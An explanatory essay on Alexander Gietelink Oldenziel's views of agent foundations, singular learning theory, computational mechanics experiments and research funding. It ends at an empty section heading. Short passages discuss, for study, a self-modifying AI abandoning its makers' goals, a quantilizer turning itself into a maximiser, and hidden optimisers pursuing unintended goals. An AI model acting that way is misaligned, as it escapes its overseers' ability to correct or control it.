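# Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel on research strategy in agent foundations

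## What Gietelink Oldenziel means by agent foundations

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel is a Dutch researcher and organiser in theoretical AI alignment, which tries to work out, largely with mathematics, how an advanced AI could reliably do what people want. They write mostly in "shortforms", running threads of brief notes on LessWrong, a forum where much alignment research first appears. Their profile there also lists longer posts up to October 2026 and, from June 2024 on, announcements for Iliad, a series of conferences, courses and fellowships in theoretical alignment. A bibliographic database lists two co-authored papers under their name, *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024) and *You Are What You Eat* (2025). None of these sets out their whole position, so readers have to piece it together from remarks, some of them only a few lines long.

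Agent foundations is conceptual and mathematical work on what agents, goals and intelligent behaviour are. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, began it to help make advanced AI safe. MIRI's original agenda included decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, for instance when other agents can read its source code and predict what it will do. It also included logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements that follow from what a reasoner already knows but that it has not had time to work out, such as the value of a distant digit of π. MIRI's researchers also studied how an agent could trust a successor smarter than itself. The agent cannot predict everything the successor will think, or it would already be as smart, so it has to reason about general properties that the successor will keep. They called this Vingean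 reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. "Embedded Agency", a later MIRI list of problems, kept most of these and added the problem of stopping parts of an agent from pursuing their own aims.

People in the field usually contrast agent foundations with prosaic alignment, which starts from current machine-learning methods and improves them by experiment. A researcher in prosaic alignment might ask people to rate a language model's answers, train the model towards the answers they rate highly, look for failures and adjust the procedure. Someone in agent foundations would ask what it means for the model to have a goal, and whether that goal would stay the same as the model became more capable.

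Gietelink Oldenziel uses "agent foundations" more broadly than MIRI did. *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, a written dialogue with two colleagues published on LessWrong in November 2023, defines it roughly as conceptual and formal work on the foundations of agency, intelligent behaviour and alignment. The three said this was broader than "old-school MIRI-type" work, which has its roots in decision theory and logic. They were not sure the old name still fitted, and had heard alternatives including "mathematical alignment" and "Agent Mechanics".

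The boundaries of this wider field are unclear. One commenter on the dialogue wanted to leave alignment itself out of the technical content. In the commenter's view, the core questions are how having goals works, how stable goals are, and whether one can build a system that optimises strongly but within limits, while the questions of what humans want and how to get an AI to want it too belong to a neighbouring field. The commenter compared researchers in the field to climate scientists, most of whom hope to reduce the harm from climate change but work on understanding the climate.

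### Murfet's waves, and a reply

An exchange in the comments on Davidmanheim's July 2023 post, *A Defense of Work on Mathematical AI Safety*, gives a fuller account of what the field is for. Eliezer Yudkowsky, once the leading advocate of agent foundations, had come to think that too little time remained before very powerful AI for the agenda to have a significant impact. Davidmanheim (2023) called that conclusion premature at best, and Daniel Murfet added a different defence in the comments. Murfet was then a mathematician at the University of Melbourne and, according to MATS's *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus, which applies singular learning theory (a statistical theory of models such as neural networks) to AI safety. He described this work as distinct from agent foundations, so he was defending a field other than his own.

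In Murfet's view, alignment problems arrive in waves, and solving one wave only lets us face the next. The first wave, the current one, is getting language models not to say objectionable things, and a couple more are just visible. Beyond those, intuition will probably be of little use. The same thing happened in physics when experiments reached very small scales and physicists had to rely on abstract mathematics, which eventually gave them new intuitions. Larger learning machines may also come closer to being optimal agents, and a theory of optimal agents would then start to describe them. Agent foundations is therefore something like quantum mechanics, one of the few sources of intuition about the fourth, fifth and sixth waves. Murfet thought it foolish to put all our effort into the first three waves and have nothing prepared for the fourth.

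The analogy is attractive, but the physicists had measurements that the old theory could not explain, and they could discard mathematics that failed to reproduce them. Nobody has measurements from wave four. Murfet's case also relies on the suggestion that scaling brings systems closer to optimal agency, a conjecture about machine learning that work in agent foundations alone cannot settle.

A reply to Murfet sets out other reasons for doing the work, but its authorship is unconfirmed. The reply agrees with the definition that Gietelink Oldenziel endorsed in the November dialogue on the breadth of the field, but its views on idealisation and interpretability can be attributed to Gietelink Oldenziel only if they wrote the reply.

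The respondent mainly objects that Murfet's defence places the subject matter in the future. In the respondent's view, agent foundations is about real agents that exist today, including humans, animals, markets, large organisations and language models, which are all agentic to some degree. The field has no settled word for these not-quite-agents, though "pseudo-agents", "pre-agents" and "egregores" are all used. The respondent suspects that the lack of a settled word helps sustain the belief that the field studies only expected-utility maximisers. Such a maximiser gives every outcome *x* a number *u*(*x*) and picks the action *a* with the largest Σ *p*(*x* | *a*) *u*(*x*), the average of those numbers weighted by how likely the action makes each outcome.

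Comments that Gietelink Oldenziel certainly wrote show the same range of interests. In one they ask how to measure the optimising power of processes like evolution in information-theoretic terms, and in another whether high-frequency trading keeps a market from reaching the social optimum. In a third they find it somewhat surprising that selection for reproductive fitness, through stand-ins such as food and status, produced creatures able to go to the moon. They take this as a hint that general intelligence is a coherent thing beyond a collection of specific abilities. If that is right, a general theory of agents would have something to describe.

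### Two hard cases: a market and a language model

A market looks a lot like an agent. Prices respond to news, goods move to where people will pay for them, and an outsider has trouble extracting money from it through a cycle of trades. A standard argument for expected utility relies on this last property. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with what they started with, but less money. Resisting this "money pump" may not be enough to show that something behaves as if it had a utility function.

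The conclusion does not follow, and *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* centers on this gap in the argument. One of its two speakers, N, who takes MIRI's side, concedes that resistance to pumping is too weak a condition, since the system must also never pass up free money.

A toy market shows the difference. Two traders make a swap only if neither loses by it and at least one gains. They can end up with allocation A, worth 3 to the first trader and 1 to the second; with B, worth 1 and 3; or with A⁻, worth 2 and 1. They will move from A⁻ to A, since the first trader gains and the second loses nothing. They won't move in either direction between A and B, or between A⁻ and B, because one of them would lose. If a single utility function *U* described the pair, these refusals would mean *U*(A) = *U*(B) = *U*(A⁻). But moving from A⁻ to A requires *U*(A) > *U*(A⁻), so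 no such *U* exists. Nobody can pump the pair for money, because no swap they accept leaves either of them worse off. They can miss gains, though, because if they start at A⁻ and are offered a swap to B, then one from B to A, they refuse the first and never reach A.

An expected-utility model of this market leaves out the disagreement between its traders, and with it the fact that where the market ends up depends on where it started. Side payments reduce this problem. If the numbers were dollars and the second trader could compensate the first, the pair would agree to move from A⁻ (a total of 3) to B (a total of 4), and would look like a maximiser of total value. How badly the model fits a real market therefore depends on how many of the conflicts between traders can be resolved with money.

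Another part of the definition is hard to apply to language models. In AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), a podcast interview, the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit compared them with the agents of active inference, a neuroscience theory in which a creature updates its predictions to fit what it senses and also acts to make what it senses fit its predictions. A person who moves a hand sees the result at once. A base model, which has only learned to predict text, takes in tokens as if they were sensory input but does not act on anything, and Kulveit called it a strange edge case. Once a company deploys the model, its outputs can change the world and so count as actions, though in 2024 the effects were slow to return to the model as input. Developers have since removed much of that delay by running models as agents that act, read the result and act again. By October 2026,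 Gietelink Oldenziel was posting about how many of these agents were running unattended.

So a deployed language model has perception, something like beliefs and, increasingly, action, but its preferences are much harder to identify. If asked to write as a miser and then as a philanthropist, the same network makes choices that no single ranking of outcomes explains. One can always make the formalism fit by assigning utility 1 to the exact sequence of events that occurred and 0 to every other, but such a function cannot be used to predict anything about the next conversation. The broad definition covers both cases, though the best-developed mathematics in the field does not yet describe either of them well.

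### Does tractability justify the ideal agent?

The respondent admits that research has mostly stuck to ideal agents, because their mathematics is tractable and the mathematics for messier ones does not exist yet. A commenter beneath *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?* made the same argument by analogy with physics, where an introduction to Newtonian mechanics begins with frictionless surfaces and simple orbits, and nobody concludes that mechanics cannot handle the real world. Not everyone there agreed that idealisation was temporary. Another commenter compared the field to non-Euclidean geometry, as the study of a strange world in which agents know their own source code and perfect predictors exist, and which sheds light on ours through surprising correspondences. A third objected that such assumptions do not define the field, and that getting rid of them is one of its major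 goals.

In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) offers a better precedent than the frictionless plane. Alan Turing worked out the theory of computation in 1936 to understand what computing is, probably without running an experiment to get past any obstacle. Altair thinks agent foundations researchers have comparable everyday experience of agents to draw on. He may be right, but engineers then built machines that closely matched Turing's model, whereas nobody is building neural networks to the specification of an ideal agent.

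"Tractable first" is a sound policy when the ideal case is a limit that real cases approach. For example, when a physicist adds a small friction term, the answer shifts a little, and it returns to the ideal one as the friction shrinks. In the toy market, however, dropping the assumption that the system can rank every pair of options leaves it with no utility function at all. If most results about ideal agents break in this way when an assumption is relaxed, then studying ideal agents teaches us little about real ones. If Murfet's conjecture is right and systems do become more nearly optimal as they grow, then the ideal agent is a limit they approach, which would support the policy.

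That suggests idealisation has gone on too long if years of new theorems about perfect reasoners produce neither a bound on how far an imperfect reasoner departs from them nor a checkable prediction about an existing market, animal or model. The respondent names no such test. It is fair to say in any given year that "the mathematics isn't there yet", but that doesn't set a date by which it should be.

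### Deconfusion and reflective stability

Another reason in the reply is deconfusion, which is research that aims to produce clearer concepts before any method or tool. An old puzzle from the field illustrates this kind of confusion. Suppose an AI is told to maximise the amount of diamond in the world, with diamond defined in terms of classical physics. If the AI then learns that the world is quantum mechanical, its picture of reality may no longer contain anything that fits the definition. Researchers have not agreed on what it would mean for the goal to carry over.

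*Why Agent Foundations?*, a LessWrong essay, gives the most concrete argument against relying on rough concepts. They fail when something optimises hard against them, as in the story of the Soviet factory that was told to produce as many nails as possible and made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The essay's example of a concept that holds up is mutual information, as used in secure electronics. If a device's radio leakage merely has zero correlation with its internal signals, an adversary may still extract information using subtler statistics. If the leakage has zero mutual information with the signals, no adversary can extract anything, however clever.

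Correlation can be zero even when mutual information is not. Let a signal *X* take the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability, and let the leak be *Y* = *X*². The covariance is E[*X*³] − E[*X*]E[*X*²] = 0, so the correlation is zero. But *Y* reveals whether *X* was 0, and the mutual information is about 0.92 bits out of the 1.58 that *X* contains. The essay calls a formulation as robust as mutual information a "True Name", and the hope is to find True Names for goals, optimisation and agency. To guard against merely feeling less confused, researchers should show, by proof and by experiment, that whatever satisfies the definition has the other properties people expect of the concept. The essay concedes that people used markets and unbreakable ciphers long before they had the theory, but argues that they also got both badly wrong many times, and that a first mistake with a powerful AI might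 leave no chance to try again.

The respondent's last argument is that humanity will inevitably delegate more and more power to AIs. On this view, its survival will then depend less on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, and more on engineering systems that are well steered and reflectively stable. A reflectively stable agent would keep its goals and its way of making decisions after examining them and being able to change them. Without this stability, an AI that can rewrite itself or design its successor might reason its way to abandoning what its makers built in. Reflective stability also gives a second reason to study ideal agents, since real agents might become like them upon reflection.

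Some researchers hope to make AI safer with quantilizers, agents that pick at random from, say, the best 1 per cent of the actions a person might ordinarily take, instead of choosing the single best one. The worry is that a quantilizer still ranks actions by a utility function, so it might see an advantage in turning itself into a full maximiser. In a signed remark, Gietelink Oldenziel replied that quantilizing agents can be reflectively stable, and pointed to forthcoming work by Alex Appel. If that work holds up, reflection need not turn every agent into a maximiser, and the class of stable agents is wider and possibly friendlier than critics of the field tend to assume.

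The contrast with interpretability seems overdrawn, though. A theorem that agents of a certain kind keep their goals is of little use until someone can tell whether a given trained network is such an agent, which requires looking inside it. *Why Agent Foundations?* combines the two by suggesting that researchers with precise definitions of an optimiser and a goal could inspect a trained system for a hidden optimiser whose goal nobody intended.

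### The empty space around MIRI

Even broadly defined, agent foundations attracted few people. In an early comment of uncertain date, Gietelink Oldenziel described themselves as "strongly on the Agent Foundations train" and wondered why so little was happening outside MIRI when people kept saying that money was almost limitless. They were replying to a post about how hard it was to engage with the material anywhere but on LessWrong. They cited a breakout session on AI safety at an Effective Altruism Global conference, which had about twelve tables on different topics, and said they were dismayed by which tables drew the most people. Another user replied that they had not realised interest was so low.

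One conference session is weak evidence about a field. But in another early comment, Gietelink Oldenziel suggested possible causes on MIRI's side: a somewhat anti-academic atmosphere, a belief that it already had the smartest people, a reluctance to spend time educating newcomers, and a lack of organisational energy. They said these were guesses and hoped someone from MIRI would answer. They also knew several people who wanted to work on agent foundations but couldn't find a way to contribute, which they thought was a waste of talent.

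## The mathematics Gietelink Oldenziel backs, and how it meets experiment

In the same comment that defended quantilizers, Gietelink Oldenziel wrote that classical learning theory is flawed because it predicts that neural networks should overfit when they don't, and that the correct way to understand this is through singular learning theory (SLT). A model overfits when it matches the accidents of its training data so closely that it does badly on new data. The comment is undated, but their interest in the subject goes back at least to May 2021, when they set out the basic definitions in the slides *Singular Information Geometry* (Gietelink Oldenziel, 2021).

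They also back computational mechanics, a theory from physics of what an optimal predictor has to remember. SLT is about which solution a learner settles on, so the two theories could both be right. Simplex, another research organisation, does with computational mechanics what Timaeus does with SLT. Gietelink Oldenziel co-authored the 2024 paper that Simplex's research builds on, and posted a short piece titled "Simplex vs Timaeus: Round One" on 1 October 2026.

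### Singular learning theory

A large network has enough parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to memorise its data. Deep networks can learn even randomly assigned labels perfectly. Older proofs that a model would do well on new data relied on showing that it was too inflexible to fit noise, so they cannot explain why the same networks generalise when the labels are real.

The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed SLT, and the Alignment Forum entry *Singular Learning Theory* lists his 2009 and 2018 textbooks as the standard references. In Filan's 2024 interview, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet described SLT as a theory of Bayesian statistics whose assumptions are weak enough to cover neural networks. A Bayesian learner spreads its belief over all parameter settings and shifts it towards those that fit the data, rather than picking a single setting.

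Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input *x* by *a* and then by *b*, and the right answer is always 0. Every setting with *a* = 0 or *b* = 0 is then perfect, and these settings form two lines that cross at a singularity. Classical formulas assume that there is one best setting at the bottom of a bowl, and they divide by a measure of the bowl's curvature, which is zero for this network. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* that neural networks in general have this problem, so the classical methods of inference do not apply to them.

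As Pepin Lehalleur (2024), in *Singular learning theory*, roughly states the key result, singularities control how well a model performs as data accumulate. The formula is

F ≈ *n*L + λ log *n*,

where *n* is the number of data points, L is the loss (the error) per point, and λ is the learning coefficient. F is the free energy of a region of parameter space, and the learner puts most of its belief in the region where F is lowest. The first term rewards accuracy. The second rewards having many nearby settings that work almost as well, since λ measures how fast the volume of near-optimal parameters shrinks as the allowed error shrinks.

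Two solutions with one parameter each illustrate this. In the first, moving the parameter by *w* from its best value adds an error of *w*², so the added error is below 0.0001 when *w* is between −0.01 and 0.01, a width of 0.02. In the second, the added error is *w*⁴, which is below 0.0001 when *w* is between −0.1 and 0.1, a width of 0.2. The width shrinks as the square root of the allowed error in the first case, so λ is 1/2, and as the fourth root in the second, so λ is 1/4.

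At *n* = 10,000, log *n* is about 9.21, and the flatter solution's second term is lower by a quarter of that, or 2.30. If both solutions fit equally well, the learner gives the flatter one about ten times as much probability. It favors the sharper solution only if the flatter one's loss per point is higher by more than 2.30/10,000, or about 0.00023. If the difference is 0.001 per point, the learner favors the flatter solution until about 1,900 data points, and the sharper, more accurate one after that. Researchers at Timaeus and elsewhere look for comparable changes in networks during training, an approach called developmental interpretability.

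For a bowl with *d* parameters, λ is *d*/2, so each added parameter raises λ by 1/2. The network with two crossing lines has two parameters, but its λ is 1/2 instead of 1. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, a popular account, argues that networks that seem to have too many parameters do not, because their effective number of parameters is much lower than the count suggests. Its acknowledgements thank Gietelink Oldenziel for feedback.

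### Does classical theory really predict overfitting?

Gietelink Oldenziel's claim treats classical theory as one thing, and it covers several. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that the odd ways in which networks generalise also occur in other models, and that long-standing frameworks already explain them. One such framework bounds the error of each possible solution separately. Before seeing any data, give every solution *h* a weight P(*h*), with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every solution satisfies

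test error ≤ training error + √[(log 1/P(*h*) + log 1/δ) / 2*n*].

The bound does not depend on the number of parameters. If a trained network compresses to 1,000 bits, its weight can be 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and with 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05, its error on new data is at most about 6 percentage points above its training error, even if the network has a billion parameters.

Even the older bounds do not strictly predict overfitting. They are guarantees, and they leave open what happens in cases they don't cover. Gietelink Oldenziel can fairly say that the best-known classical bounds gave no reason to expect large networks to work. The claim that SLT is the one correct explanation is stronger, and Wilson's argument counts against it.

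*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* argues that a theory of generalisation has to explain why networks tend to find simple functions among all those that fit the training data. It adds that generalisation is mysterious only when data are scarce relative to what the network could express. This is awkward for SLT, because its exact results hold as the number of data points *n* goes to infinity while the network stays the same size.

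SLT also explains a preference for flat solutions, but a flat solution is not necessarily a simple one. If we write the parameter of the first solution above, which has error *w*², as *w* = *u*³, the model can still express exactly the same functions. But the error becomes *u*⁶, and if the learner starts with its belief spread evenly over *u*, λ falls from 1/2 to 1/6. So λ depends on how an architecture encodes its functions, and someone has to show that the flat solutions are the ones that generalise in real architectures.

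### SLT at realistic data sizes

*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, a LessWrong note sympathetic to the field, presents the most detailed technical objection, which is that the theorem is true but real networks probably never reach the conditions in which it applies. In the worst case, the amount of data needed to guarantee the approximation grows exponentially with the number of parameters, and networks have very many. The note describes this as a weak argument by itself, because formulas often work in practice long before worst-case bounds guarantee that they will.

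Its other general argument, which is harder to dismiss, is that an exact singularity is fragile, and almost any small imperfection removes it. For example, a small extra term could change the error of the flat solution above to *w*⁴ + 0.01*w*². With 100 data points, the *w*⁴ term mostly dominates, and the solution behaves as if λ were about 1/4. With a million data points, the small term dominates and λ is 1/2, the ordinary value for a bowl. The theorem gives λ = 1/2, but the flatness that made the solution interesting appears only with fewer data points, where the theorem guarantees nothing.

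According to the note, SLT's predictions fail in two cases. One is a network that learns to add numbers on a clock face, so that 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. Such networks can memorise their examples first and learn the general rule much later, which researchers call grokking. Experiments confirm the predictions that a different theory, borrowed from the physics of systems with many parts, makes for this network. To a first approximation, each neuron's weights are a random draw from a fixed distribution, and the leading part of the free energy comes from the number of neurons rather than from a singularity. Under SLT, λ should be a rational number, but the corresponding quantity here is not.

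The second case is factoring a large table of weights into two smaller ones, a standard way to adapt language models efficiently. How well a small factorisation can work depends on the table's singular values, which measure how much each independent pattern in the table contributes. SLT gives a useful answer if some of these values are exactly zero and the rest are clearly above zero. In real networks most of them fall off gradually, roughly as *i*^−α for the *i*-th largest, with α between 0.3 and 0.5, so no cutoff clearly separates large values from negligible ones. Suppose α = 0.4, and one keeps the first 100 values and treats the others as zero. A value *s* counts as large only if the amount of data, *n*, is well above 1/*s*², and as zero only if *n* is well below it. In suitable units, *n* would have to be both well above about 39.8 for the 100th value and well below about 40.1 for the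 101st, which is impossible.

These are serious problems for the claim that SLT is the correct way to understand generalisation, but they matter less for the experiments SLT has inspired. Researchers can estimate λ in a trained network by letting its weights move at random near the solution and multiplying the average extra loss by *n*. This gives the correct values, 1/2 and 1/4, in the two one-parameter examples. The estimate can be informative even where the theorem does not apply. A paper with Nina Panickssery, praised in the note, used it on networks learning clock arithmetic. The estimate tracked the length of the learned algorithm, both in networks that had found the general rule and in ones that had only memorised.

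Garrett Baker and colleagues at Timaeus used susceptibilities to study changes in the training data. In physics, a susceptibility is how strongly a system responds to a small push, such as iron's response to a magnet. Here the push is a shift in the mix of text the network trains on. The note also calls this result elegant and Timaeus's approach underexplored, but would classify both as "thermodynamic interpretation" of machine learning. On this reading, Gietelink Oldenziel has backed a productive research programme for a partly wrong reason, though the note leaves open that singularities might still matter in some smaller set of variables than the weights themselves.

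### What a predictor has to remember

Filan (2024) interviews the two founders of Simplex about computational mechanics in *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*. Computational mechanics starts by grouping together all pasts that lead to the same predictions about the future. A predictor only needs to know which group the past belongs to and can forget everything else.

Imagine a machine with two possible hidden states, equally likely at the start and fixed from then on. In the first state it emits "0" with probability 0.8, and in the second with probability 0.2; otherwise it emits "1". An observer who sees a "0" applies Bayes' rule, and belief in the first state goes from 0.5 to

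(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

A second "0" raises it to 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94. If a "1" follows, the belief falls back to 0.8, its value after the first symbol. An observer who has seen 0, 0, 1 therefore makes the same predictions as one who has seen a single 0. The belief depends only on how many more zeros than ones have appeared. In this example, the belief state is a pair of probabilities that add up to 1, so one can draw it as a point on a line.

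Gietelink Oldenziel planned a series of introductory posts on this subject with a co-author named Adam (very probably Adam Shai). The posts would lead up to the work of James Crutchfield, the physicist most associated with computational mechanics. In a comment, they said they hoped the series would be "somewhat of an ode to information theory as a tool for interpretability".

### The Mess3 experiment

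Simplex tested whether transformers, the networks behind language models, keep belief states like these. The researchers used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. Unlike the machine above, Mess3 can change its hidden state at every step. They trained a transformer to predict the next letter in strings such as ABABCAB. The training data contained only the letters, not the hidden states or the correct beliefs.

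The theory predicts a specific shape for an ideal observer's beliefs. A belief about three states is three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. Each letter moves the point by its own fixed rule. After one letter the point can be in three places, after two letters up to nine, and after three up to 27. Plotting the points for all long strings produces a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. This shape comes from the way the observer's beliefs move, and nothing in the letters themselves looks like it.

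The researchers then looked for the fractal in the residual stream, the list of numbers that a transformer holds for each position in the text and that each layer adds to, and found it there. The network represented it linearly, meaning that a weighted sum of those numbers recovers each coordinate of the belief. The result is strong because the researchers derived an intricate shape in advance and had little room to adjust it afterwards. It is also a counterexample, in the case of prediction, to the complaint that theory in this field never yields anything testable.

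Simplex later studied how a transformer can do this. Bayes' rule updates beliefs one symbol at a time, while attention, the part of a transformer that collects information from earlier positions, adds up contributions from all of them at once. Simplex worked out the best beliefs a predictor could form under that restriction. For Mess3, these beliefs form a visibly different shape from the full fractal. The researchers expected the restricted shape to appear after the first attention layer and the full fractal only after the next stage of processing. They found roughly this, with some deviations they had not explained. They also predicted how heavily the network would weight older letters. When the hidden state keeps changing, old evidence becomes less informative at a rate set by the process. If each step halves its value, for example, a letter three steps back should count for an eighth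 as much.

Another extension concerns in-context learning, the ability of a language model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Simplex trained networks on tosses from 29 coins, with chances of heads running from 1/30 to 29/30. Given a new string of tosses, a network has to infer which coin produced it. If the coin is fair, an ideal observer's predictions get worse before they improve. Its expected loss on the first toss is 1 bit, the minimum possible for a fair coin. After that toss it suspects a biased coin, so its expected loss on the second rises to about 1.07 bits. The loss returns to 1 bit as evidence accumulates. The trained networks showed the same temporary rise. Since a fair coin is as simple as a task can be, the rise must come from the other coins in the training data.

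In a third project, the researchers used processes that no finite classical machine can generate, but that a very small system can generate if it follows the rules of quantum theory or still more general rules. Transformers and recurrent networks, an older design that reads one symbol at a time, both learned this compact representation. The networks ran on ordinary computers, and only the mathematics of the representation was quantum.

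In all these experiments the researchers wrote the process that generated the data, so they could calculate the right beliefs. They couldn't do this for English, because nobody knows its hidden states. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for such shapes in a language model, with support from Simplex, and called it an open question whether models of natural text have them.

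### From prediction to agency

Experiments have shown that networks trained on small artificial processes represent the beliefs of an ideal observer, and that estimates of λ can track the complexity of what a network has learned. Neither is yet a result about agents. Two chess programs could have identical beliefs about a position while one tries to win and the other tries to lose, so a perfect map of those beliefs would not reveal which program was which. In the terms of expected utility, computational mechanics has a lot to contribute on the probabilities *p* and so far little on the utilities *u*.

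Simplex's work on in-context learning comes closest to closing the gap. The researchers suggest that a model could distinguish between personas as it does between coins, with a prompt shifting its belief about which persona is writing. That would help with a model that can write as a miser and then as a philanthropist, because its apparent preferences would depend on a measurable belief. However, the experiments used coins, and the extension to personas has not been tested.

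SLT might help in a similar way. If two solutions do equally well in training but would pursue different goals in use, their learning coefficients might indicate which one training is more likely to find. Using the theory this way would require knowing which regions of parameter space correspond to which goals, and that is most of the original problem. The usual theory of generalisation also assumes that new data resemble the old, while alignment researchers often worry about what an AI will do in situations unlike its training. Simplex expects behaviour in those situations to depend on the details of the architecture, which its researchers want to study next.

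A commenter on Simplex's summary raised a different doubt, that such basic research might help AI capabilities more than safety. In a separate comment, on a post about secrecy, Gietelink Oldenziel agreed that theoretical insight into agency and intelligence has a real chance of leading to more capable AI. They had looked into going "full paranoid mode" with their own work and mostly decided against it.

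### Mathematics that starts from the agent

Some of the mathematics Gietelink Oldenziel writes about deals with agents more directly but has less contact with experiment. One example is imprecise probability, in which a reasoner holds a convex set of probability distributions (one that also contains every mixture of its members) instead of a single distribution. With a single distribution, someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about the coin may both give heads a probability of 0.5. With a set, the first person still gives 0.5, but the second might give the whole range from 0.3 to 0.7. This separates chance in the world from ignorance about it. Imprecise probability may suit an agent too small to hold a complete model of its environment.

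Gietelink Oldenziel was interested in what they call concept splintering, where two definitions are equivalent in one theory but not in a more general one. For example, a person who assigns heads a probability of 0.5 would pay at most 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 on heads, and would sell one for no less than 50 cents. Either price could serve as the definition of probability. A cautious person whose set of probabilities runs from 0.3 to 0.7 would pay at most 30 cents and sell for no less than 70, so the two definitions give different answers.

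Their comments also cover theories of concurrency, which deal with many processes running at once, and finite factored sets, a framework for working out what causes what without being given the relevant variables in advance. Gietelink Oldenziel questioned whether academic work had already covered finite factored sets. David Reber replied that he had not said so. He meant that many academics were already asking the same question, and that people who don't know their work are unlikely to find something new. His warning is fair, since the field does much of its research on a forum.

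They also remark that quantilizers can be reflectively stable. A quantilizer that picks from the best 1 per cent of a person's ordinary actions can make any given action at most 100 times as likely as it was for the person. If people would build a dangerous maximiser in one decision out of a million, the quantilizer would do so in at most one out of 10,000. That risk is small for a single choice, but over 10,000 independent choices at that rate, the chance of building at least one is about 63 per cent, and one may be enough. The limit on each action therefore does not make the agent stable. A proof of stability would have to cover everything the agent does over its lifetime, including any changes it makes to how it chooses.

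## How to choose, staff and fund theoretical research

In a shortform on how to run science, Gietelink Oldenziel argues that new research is inherently illegible, meaning that an outsider without deep knowledge of the field cannot judge its promise. In 2020, for example, a funder comparing singular learning theory, computational mechanics and imprecise probability would have needed years of study to tell which deserved money.

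Gietelink Oldenziel argues that if a project's promise were plain to everyone, somebody would already have done it. As a science advances, its concepts also move further from common sense, so mostly only people deep inside the field can see the value of the remaining work. Funders and managers without that knowledge choose projects they can understand. Research then has to satisfy its least informed stakeholder, which biases it towards the simple and short-sighted and gives interest groups something to fight over. Gietelink Oldenziel concludes that scientific management probably does worse than simpler rules, such as giving money to smart people or awarding grants by lottery.

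The first step explains why the good projects left over are hard to recognise. But bad projects are left over too, because nobody wanted to do them, so a funder can't infer much from illegibility alone. *IdeaTaste* (2026) offers some evidence about leftover projects by comparing more than 90,000 research proposals, which language models wrote from the literature up to 2025, with the papers that people published in 2026. In a blinded review, experts gave the lowest marks to proposals whose ideas no human paper shared. Most of these ideas seem to have been unexplored because they were weak, although they came from language models and a year gives a field little time to catch up with a good idea.

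### Thomas's objection, and what one bit means

A commenter whom Gietelink Oldenziel addresses as Thomas wanted data, because people retell stories of serendipitous discovery for their appeal as stories. Thomas suggested going through the Nobel laureates and checking whether their research had looked promising before it produced results. Gietelink Oldenziel warned of hindsight bias and thought the burden of proof was on anyone who believes that progress is legible, because predicting which directions will be fruitful means betting against the market of other scientists. The laureates would also be an incomplete sample, because they exclude everyone whose work looked just as promising and failed.

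Gietelink Oldenziel expects most scientific progress to come by conventional routes, from young, smart people at prestigious universities and laboratories, in fields with good feedback loops or a strong record, rather than from ignored outsiders. They said that judging a direction beyond broad predictors like these takes inside knowledge. Agent foundations does badly on the broad predictors because its feedback loops are weak, so the case for funding it has to rest on inside knowledge.

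Thomas then distinguished legibility to laypeople from legibility to other experts. A layperson may be lost, but a truth-seeking expert can understand, without spending huge amounts of time, why a colleague's direction might work. The belief Thomas called the weakest was that researchers usually have less than one bit of advantage over other experts in predicting whether their own framework will succeed, unless they have private information such as the result of a crucial experiment. Those who fail may be almost as confident beforehand as those who succeed. On this view, the research is legible enough to other experts, but its success is hard to predict.

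One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A one-bit advantage in forecasting doubles the odds. If well-informed colleagues give a framework a 20 per cent chance, the odds are 1 to 4, and a researcher with one extra bit in its favour can justify odds of 2 to 4, or 33 per cent. Five extra bits would multiply the odds by 32, to 8 to 1, or 89 per cent. If Thomas is right, a panel of experts can choose projects almost as well as the researchers can. If the advantage is closer to five bits, the panel will reject a lot of work that its proposers have good reason to believe in.

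Gietelink Oldenziel liked the distinction between laypeople and experts but disputed the figure of one bit. A single answered question could cancel an advantage that small, and they thought the most successful researchers had a much larger one. They would look for it in whether a researcher can explain in detail why the other approaches will fail, rather than in the researcher's confidence about their own approach. Gietelink Oldenziel said that very successful researchers often give such explanations in private conversation, but admitted that this was anecdotal.

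The two may be measuring different things. Suppose experts take 16 approaches to a problem equally seriously, and only one will work. A researcher who can rule out 12 of them knows two bits more than the other experts, and each remaining approach now has a 25 per cent chance of working instead of about 6. That researcher may still be quite unsure about their own approach, as Thomas would expect. A funder choosing between groups would want one with this sort of knowledge, and could test for it by recording why each group expects its rivals to fail and checking a few years later who was right.

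### Legible work that nobody does

Another commenter disputed the first premise, arguing that scientists may leave a legible path untaken because taking it would cause them to lose status. The commenter's example was airborne transmission of viruses such as those that cause the common cold, which researchers neglected for a long time though the question is not hard to understand. Gietelink Oldenziel called this a good point and asked for more examples. The commenter suggested Judea Pearl's work on causality and Philip Tetlock's on forecasting, and thought both could have come twenty years earlier.

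This matters for funding because neglected but legible work suits an outsider, who can see its promise and has no standing in the field to lose. A third commenter said that in psychology and neuroscience, scientists pick the grantees and tend to favour research they understand, so money keeps going to a direction that became popular long ago. If that is right, moving decisions from outside managers to scientists will not remove the bias towards familiar work.

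### How well do experts judge proposals?

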